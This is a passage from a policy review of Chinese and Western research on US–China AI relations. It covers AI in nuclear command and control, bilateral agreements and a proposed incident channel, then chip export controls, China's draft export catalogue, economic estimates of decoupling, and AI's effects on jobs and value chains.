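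Su and Yuan's collection comes closer to the military because it includes writing from institutes linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). One Chinese text names three ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons: to analyse intelligence and support decisions, to improve command and control, and to give launchers more autonomy. Chinese specialists therefore discuss such uses in print, but this does not show that the PLA has adopted any of them. Two PLA analysts in the collection took their account of AI in the nuclear field from a 2019 article by James Johnson in a Western journal, so even writing by military analysts may be better evidence of what Chinese officers read than of what they do.

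To judge how militaries use AI in practice, an outsider would need to know which warning systems use it, how often they raise false alarms, how many minutes a commander has to decide, and whether officers in exercises ever override it. Governments keep most of this secret, so Ding and Jiang have the same difficulty studying the Pentagon that American analysts have studying the PLA.

### What the rivals have agreed on

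The United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements during the Cold War despite their rivalry. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University, another contributor to the 2026 collection, describes the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to decode an important letter from Nikita Khrushchev to John F. Kennedy. Both governments saw the delay as a danger, and in June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct link. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, and again in 1971 and 1973. Dong writes that the hotline several times gave leaders a few hours in which they did not have to react, though it settled none of the underlying conflicts.

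Neither the hotline nor the understanding that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden reached in Lima in November 2024 required either side to give up weapons or accept inspections. (Qi misdates the understanding to December.) Shanahan, a retired American general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, describes the understanding in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) as part of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch.

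That leaves much uncovered. A president who approves a launch because an AI system has wrongly reported incoming missiles is still formally in control. Qi similarly argues that AI enters nuclear decisions at many places in a large system of people and machines, so keeping it out of the final launch decision is not enough. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic and may not be desirable. Sun would have the two countries look for risks at each step in deploying and deciding to use nuclear weapons, then agree on further red lines. Sun would also invite Britain, France and Russia to adopt the 2024 principle.

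Limits on conventional weapons are harder to agree on. Both governments have said publicly that humans should stay in charge. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, and that senior officials review some autonomous weapons. China told the UN in 2022 that highly autonomous weapons could be acceptable as long as they remained under human control. Su and Yuan point out that China has not defined the "responsible" development it calls for, and they doubt that Beijing will propose any limit on developing military AI. The Pentagon's "appropriate" is hardly more precise, so both governments can keep building these weapons without breaking their promises.

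Official talks have moved slowly since the Geneva meeting of May 2024. After Trump returned to office, the two leaders said at Busan in 2025 that they would continue to cooperate on AI, and in Beijing in May 2026 they agreed to open a government dialogue. Both governments remained willing to talk after the change of US president, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Lang. But an agreement to talk is weaker evidence than an agreed principle, and it does not show that the session reportedly planned for mid-September 2026 took place or produced a rule.

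The record so far fits a modest version of Lang's argument. Despite their rivalry, the United States and China have been able to agree where they share a danger and restraint requires little sacrifice, but the rivalry has kept them from any agreement that would require inspections or giving up an advantage. The unified global rules that Lang wants would probably require both.

Qi's proposed next step, which stays within those limits, is a channel between the two governments for incidents involving AI. Its purpose is deliberately narrow. Officials would use it to find out whether a dangerous anomaly was real, whether someone had faked it, and whether it was still spreading, but not to resolve a crisis or assign blame. Each side would fill in a short form agreed in advance, giving the time of the incident, the sectors affected, how confident it was about the cause, any signs of disguise, and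 what it had done to contain the problem. Such a channel might be needed because, as Xiao explains, governments may mistake a malfunction for an attack as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque. But a government that filled in the form honestly would reveal to a rival which of its own systems had just failed, and Sun doubts that either side is ready for much openness about its most sensitive weapons.

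## Economic studies of chip controls, decoupling and AI

IWEP's economists, including Xu Qiyuan, first studied the US–China conflict through trade. Dong Yan, who co-wrote the 2011 paper on tariff retaliation, published a 2018 study of sanctions among the United States, the European Union and Russia, according to RePEc. RePEc lists only staff who registered with it, and its newest entry for the institute dates from 2019, three years before the main chip controls, so it does not show what IWEP's economists have written about chips since then. The clearest estimates of the controls' effects come from economists at Chinese universities, at other CASS institutes and abroad. IWEP's journals have published some related work by outsiders.

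### How the American chip controls work

Before 2022 Washington mostly restricted Chinese technology companies one at a time, by putting them on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The October 2022 rule covered a whole industry. Nordin (2023), in *EU-U.S. Convergence on China Chip Sanctions*, explains that the rule cut off advanced chips and the equipment China would need to make them.

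Under the rule's "foreign direct product" principle, a chip made in Taiwan falls under American law if its maker used certain American technology or software. Washington had first applied the principle strictly to Huawei. Yang Shuiqing of the CASS Institute of American Studies told Beijing Review (2022) that the October rule extended the principle to 28 more Chinese entities and to advanced computing as a whole.

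Biden's officials called their policy "small yard, high fence", meaning tight control of a few critical technologies. According to a Fudan University analysis, the controls kept expanding to cover chips, equipment, software and high-bandwidth memory. Under Trump, policy has gone back and forth. Washington licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H20, but shipments of that generation had stopped by late November 2026.

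These rules left a gap, because they applied to the place where a chip was and not to the person using it. A Chinese company could rent chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in BIS (2026), announced a rule to close the gap. Unusually, the announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the main changes, which took effect on 19 November:

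- Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips for a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China.
- Exporters need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers whose headquarters are in the United States.
- Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips fall under the controls unless Washington has approved the designer, and they now have fewer ways to show otherwise.

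China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it broke understandings between the two governments, as the state news agency Xinhua reported in *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026).

### China's own export list

A month earlier, China had proposed controls of its own. Announcement No. 48 of 16 October, from China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry, would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that China bans or restricts from export. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The public had until 15 November to comment, but from the outset a company had to register before it sold a listed technology abroad, licensed it for use abroad or passed to a foreign owner. The last case would cover a Chinese AI start-up that a foreign company wants to buy.

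The draft would ban 14 of the 40 technologies outright and require a licence for the other 26, according to Xinhua's *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revision of the Export Catalogue* (2026). The ban covers AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and the licence requirement covers AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. According to Token Runner's explainer *Beijing's Turn* (2026), the draft's annex would require a licence for a large model if its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, it had at least two trillion parameters, or it ranked in the world's top ten on public tests.

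The exemptions are wide, and they cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. They also cover selling access to a restricted model through an app or a programming interface, because the model itself stays in China. Installing the model on a foreign customer's machines, however, would count as an export. Beijing would therefore let its companies sell the service while keeping control of the know-how.

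The ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that the revision was routine, targeted no country and would help keep AI under human control. The ban on malicious-code generators and the licence requirement for tools that find vulnerabilities fit that explanation. The licence requirement for any model in the world's top ten is harder to explain by safety alone, because it depends on the model's rank rather than its capabilities. It also seems inconsistent with China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposes using technology monopolies to cut the AI supply chain.

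### What the restrictions cost

Cui Lianbiao, Weng Shimei and colleagues (2022), in *International Embargo Alliances, Supply Chain Disruption Risk and China's Macroeconomic Vulnerability*, estimated what China would lose if different groups of countries embargoed chip sales to it. They work at a university in Anhui and at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, not at IWEP. Their model divides the world into 13 regions and 12 sectors, and prices adjust until supply meets demand in every market. In the extreme case, where China could import no chips, its real GDP that year would fall by 0.49 percent, its exports by 8.02 percent and its employment by 0.18 percent.

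China's GDP was roughly 120 trillion yuan in 2022, so a loss of 0.49 percent is about 590 billion yuan, or about 420 yuan per person. About 750 million people were employed, so the fall in employment amounts to about 1.35 million jobs, close to the study's figure of 1.36 million additional unemployed.

That is a mild recession in one industry, but the model's estimate of the damage is probably too low. The model has only twelve sectors, too few to separate AI processors from the chips in washing machines. The estimate also covers a single year, so it leaves out the growth China would lose later if its companies could not train competitive AI models.

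Cui and colleagues also found that an American embargo would do little harm if Washington acted alone, and much more if South Korea and others joined, but South Korea would then lose more than the United States. It could gain by staying out. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a study for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion in chip sales in the first year after a complete break with China. South Korean firms would gain about $21 billion, European Union firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion and mainland Chinese firms only $9 billion. Allies therefore have a commercial reason to fill the gap that American companies leave, which helps explain why Washington extends its own law to factories abroad. Long wants controls kept to a minimum. The $77 billion is not an estimate of what the present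 rules cost, because a complete break goes far beyond them.

The institute's journal, *China & World Economy*, has published outside researchers' work on both countries' losses from decoupling and tariffs. Zhang and Shi of Fudan University wrote *The US Unanticipated Costs of Decoupling from China* (2020). In *A Quantitative Analysis of the US–China Trade Tension*, Ning, Qin and Ma (2025) simulated a 30 percent increase in American tariffs on Chinese goods, using a model of how industries in different countries supply one another. In the simulation, China's exports to the United States fell by 59.1 percent for intermediate goods, such as parts, and by 52.7 percent for final goods. These figures do not apply to chips, because a buyer can pay a tariff but cannot buy a chip if the export licence is refused.

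Technology also crosses borders when companies invest abroad, which ordinary trade models leave out. *Impact of Technological Decoupling between the United States and China* (Jinji and Ozawa, 2024), a Japanese study, includes it in a model of 89 countries. In the model, restricting both trade and technology transfer left the United States, China and the world worse off. Chinese protection of technology also had large effects on countries that receive a lot of that technology, which may include customers of the industries on the October list. The data are from 2016, before the tariff war and well before generative AI.

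### Whether controls speed up self-reliance

Opponents argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Several Chinese studies, none of them from IWEP, have looked for this effect in company data.

Yu Dianfan, Wang Jiaxi and Zhang Jiacai (2022), in *The Impact of Export Controls on the Innovation of Chinese Firms*, combined customs records with data on listed companies from 2010 to 2017. They found that the Entity List reduced innovation at first, because companies got worse imported inputs, did less business abroad and had less money for research, but pushed them to innovate on their own in the longer run. Liu Bin and Li Qiujing (2023), in *US Export Controls on China and Chinese Firms' Innovation*, studied listed manufacturers from 2013 to 2021. They found that under the controls, spending on innovation rose immediately and stayed higher, while its results fell,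 though this decline shrank over time.

Zheng Shilin and Zhang Rongjia, of the CASS institute for quantitative and technological economics, are more optimistic in *Industrial Chain Risk and Breakthroughs in Chinese Firms' Independent Innovation*, which examines the effect of the US export control law of August 2018. They found that upstream companies, which supply parts and materials to others, became more innovative because foreign suppliers had left a gap in the home market and the government helped to fill it. Yu and colleagues had found upstream companies among those whose innovation suffered most, but their data end before the 2018 law, so both results may be right for their own period. It is hard to tell how much of the later gain came from the controls and how much from subsidies.

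Yu's sample and Liu and Li's both end before October 2022, and a company can spend more on research without producing a competitive AI chip. Zheng and Zhang cite as successes the Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip in Huawei's 2023 phone and DeepSeek's AI models of January 2025. The phone is good evidence for their case, but the models are weaker evidence because DeepSeek trained them on Nvidia chips designed to comply with the American limits of 2022.

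Chinese commentators see uneven progress. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes analysts who say that Huawei and Cambricon chips can already handle many inference tasks (running a finished model). Training the most advanced models is harder. The telecom analyst Xiang Ligang said that the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, remain a bottleneck and that the gap with top American models "could persist for quite some time". SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, increased its monthly capacity by about a tenth in the year to September 2026, but that figure includes wafers for every kind of chip.

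Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how American policy could change the gap between the total computing power installed in the United States and the total that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. In one scenario, Trump makes deals and lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, Washington stops smuggling and unauthorised rental and withdraws the H200 licences.

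| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking stays weak | Gap in 2030 if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the United States had 100 units of computing power in 2030, Chinese companies would have 20 under a policy of deals if Chinese chipmaking stayed weak, and 33 if it grew strongly. Under strict enforcement, they would have 6 or 20. Rhodium assumes these levels of chipmaking growth, so its figures can't be used to test whether controls cause it. But if Chinese chipmaking stayed weak under deals and grew strongly only because of strict enforcement, the United States would have five times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2030 under either policy. With strict enforcement, China would have had much less computing power in 2027 but would depend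 far less on American chips afterwards.

The dispute is therefore largely about timing. Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls expect AI systems to take over much of the work of building their successors soon, perhaps within months. If that gives the leader a lasting advantage, a shortage of chips in 2027 matters more than a Chinese chip industry in 2030. They add that the United States can risk slowing its own development for safety only if China slows down too. This is their best argument, but it depends on a forecast about AI that cannot be confirmed from Rhodium's figures.

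Jensen Huang of Nvidia regards self-improving AI as another step in normal development. On that view, no decisive moment will come, and Washington would do better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* supports part of this argument. It reports that Chinese-made AI processors are gaining customers and local equipment makers are gaining market share, and concludes that the controls limit China's access in the short term but make its push for autonomy more urgent.

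The evidence for a slowdown in the next few years is stronger than the evidence that controls will leave China with more computing power by 2030. But a good model depends on more than computing power, and the controls may not stay strict. Rhodium Group expects muddled policy because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree. In *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures*, two Chinese economists similarly expect American business interests, party disputes and reluctant allies to hold Washington back. They advise Beijing to improve relations with those allies and to keep talking to the United States.

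### AI, jobs and global value chains

Besides the Yellow Book's passage on AI and employment, IWEP has published articles on narrower subjects in *The Journal of World Economy*, including *Digital Trade Rules and the Export of AI Hardware Products* (Liu, Zhu and Li, 2026) and *Artificial Intelligence Technological Change and Population Growth* (Wang and Guo, 2026). Two studies from outside the institute deal more directly with value chains and jobs.

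In a global value chain, a product's design, manufacture and sale are spread over several countries. In *Digital Intelligence, Value-Chain Trade and Global Production Networks*, Xie Jie, Lu Dongzi and colleagues (2025) used a model of many countries and industries to simulate how these chains change when digital and AI products become cheaper. They checked the result statistically with a Bartik instrument, which typically predicts each country's exposure from its earlier mix of industries and from worldwide trends. This helps separate the technology's effect on trade from trade's effect on the technology.

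Cheaper digital technology increased trade within value chains, most of all in countries with many strong trading links. The trade network also became denser and more concentrated around its core economies. Jobs and wages responded only once the technology passed a threshold, which was higher in countries with surplus labour. The study's main weakness is that it groups AI with robots and other digital technology, so the share of the effect that comes from AI is unknown. Still, if well-connected countries gain most, China and the United States would lose some of the benefit of AI by decoupling, as well as some of their existing trade. Poorer countries at the edge of the network might gain little without the help that China's official Initiative promises.

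Cai Fang (2025), a labour economist at CASS but not at IWEP, warns that AI may create fewer jobs than it destroys, and create them later. Cai disputes the idea that companies can raise productivity only by using less labour, and wants law and policy to steer developers away from replacing workers. The article makes a policy argument and does not estimate how many jobs are at risk. It opens with two speeches by Xi Jinping as its guide, but it is franker about the harm AI could do in China than most of IWEP's writing on AI governance. Its advice would be hard to follow in a race with the United States, because a government that fears falling behind has little reason to discourage its companies from automating.
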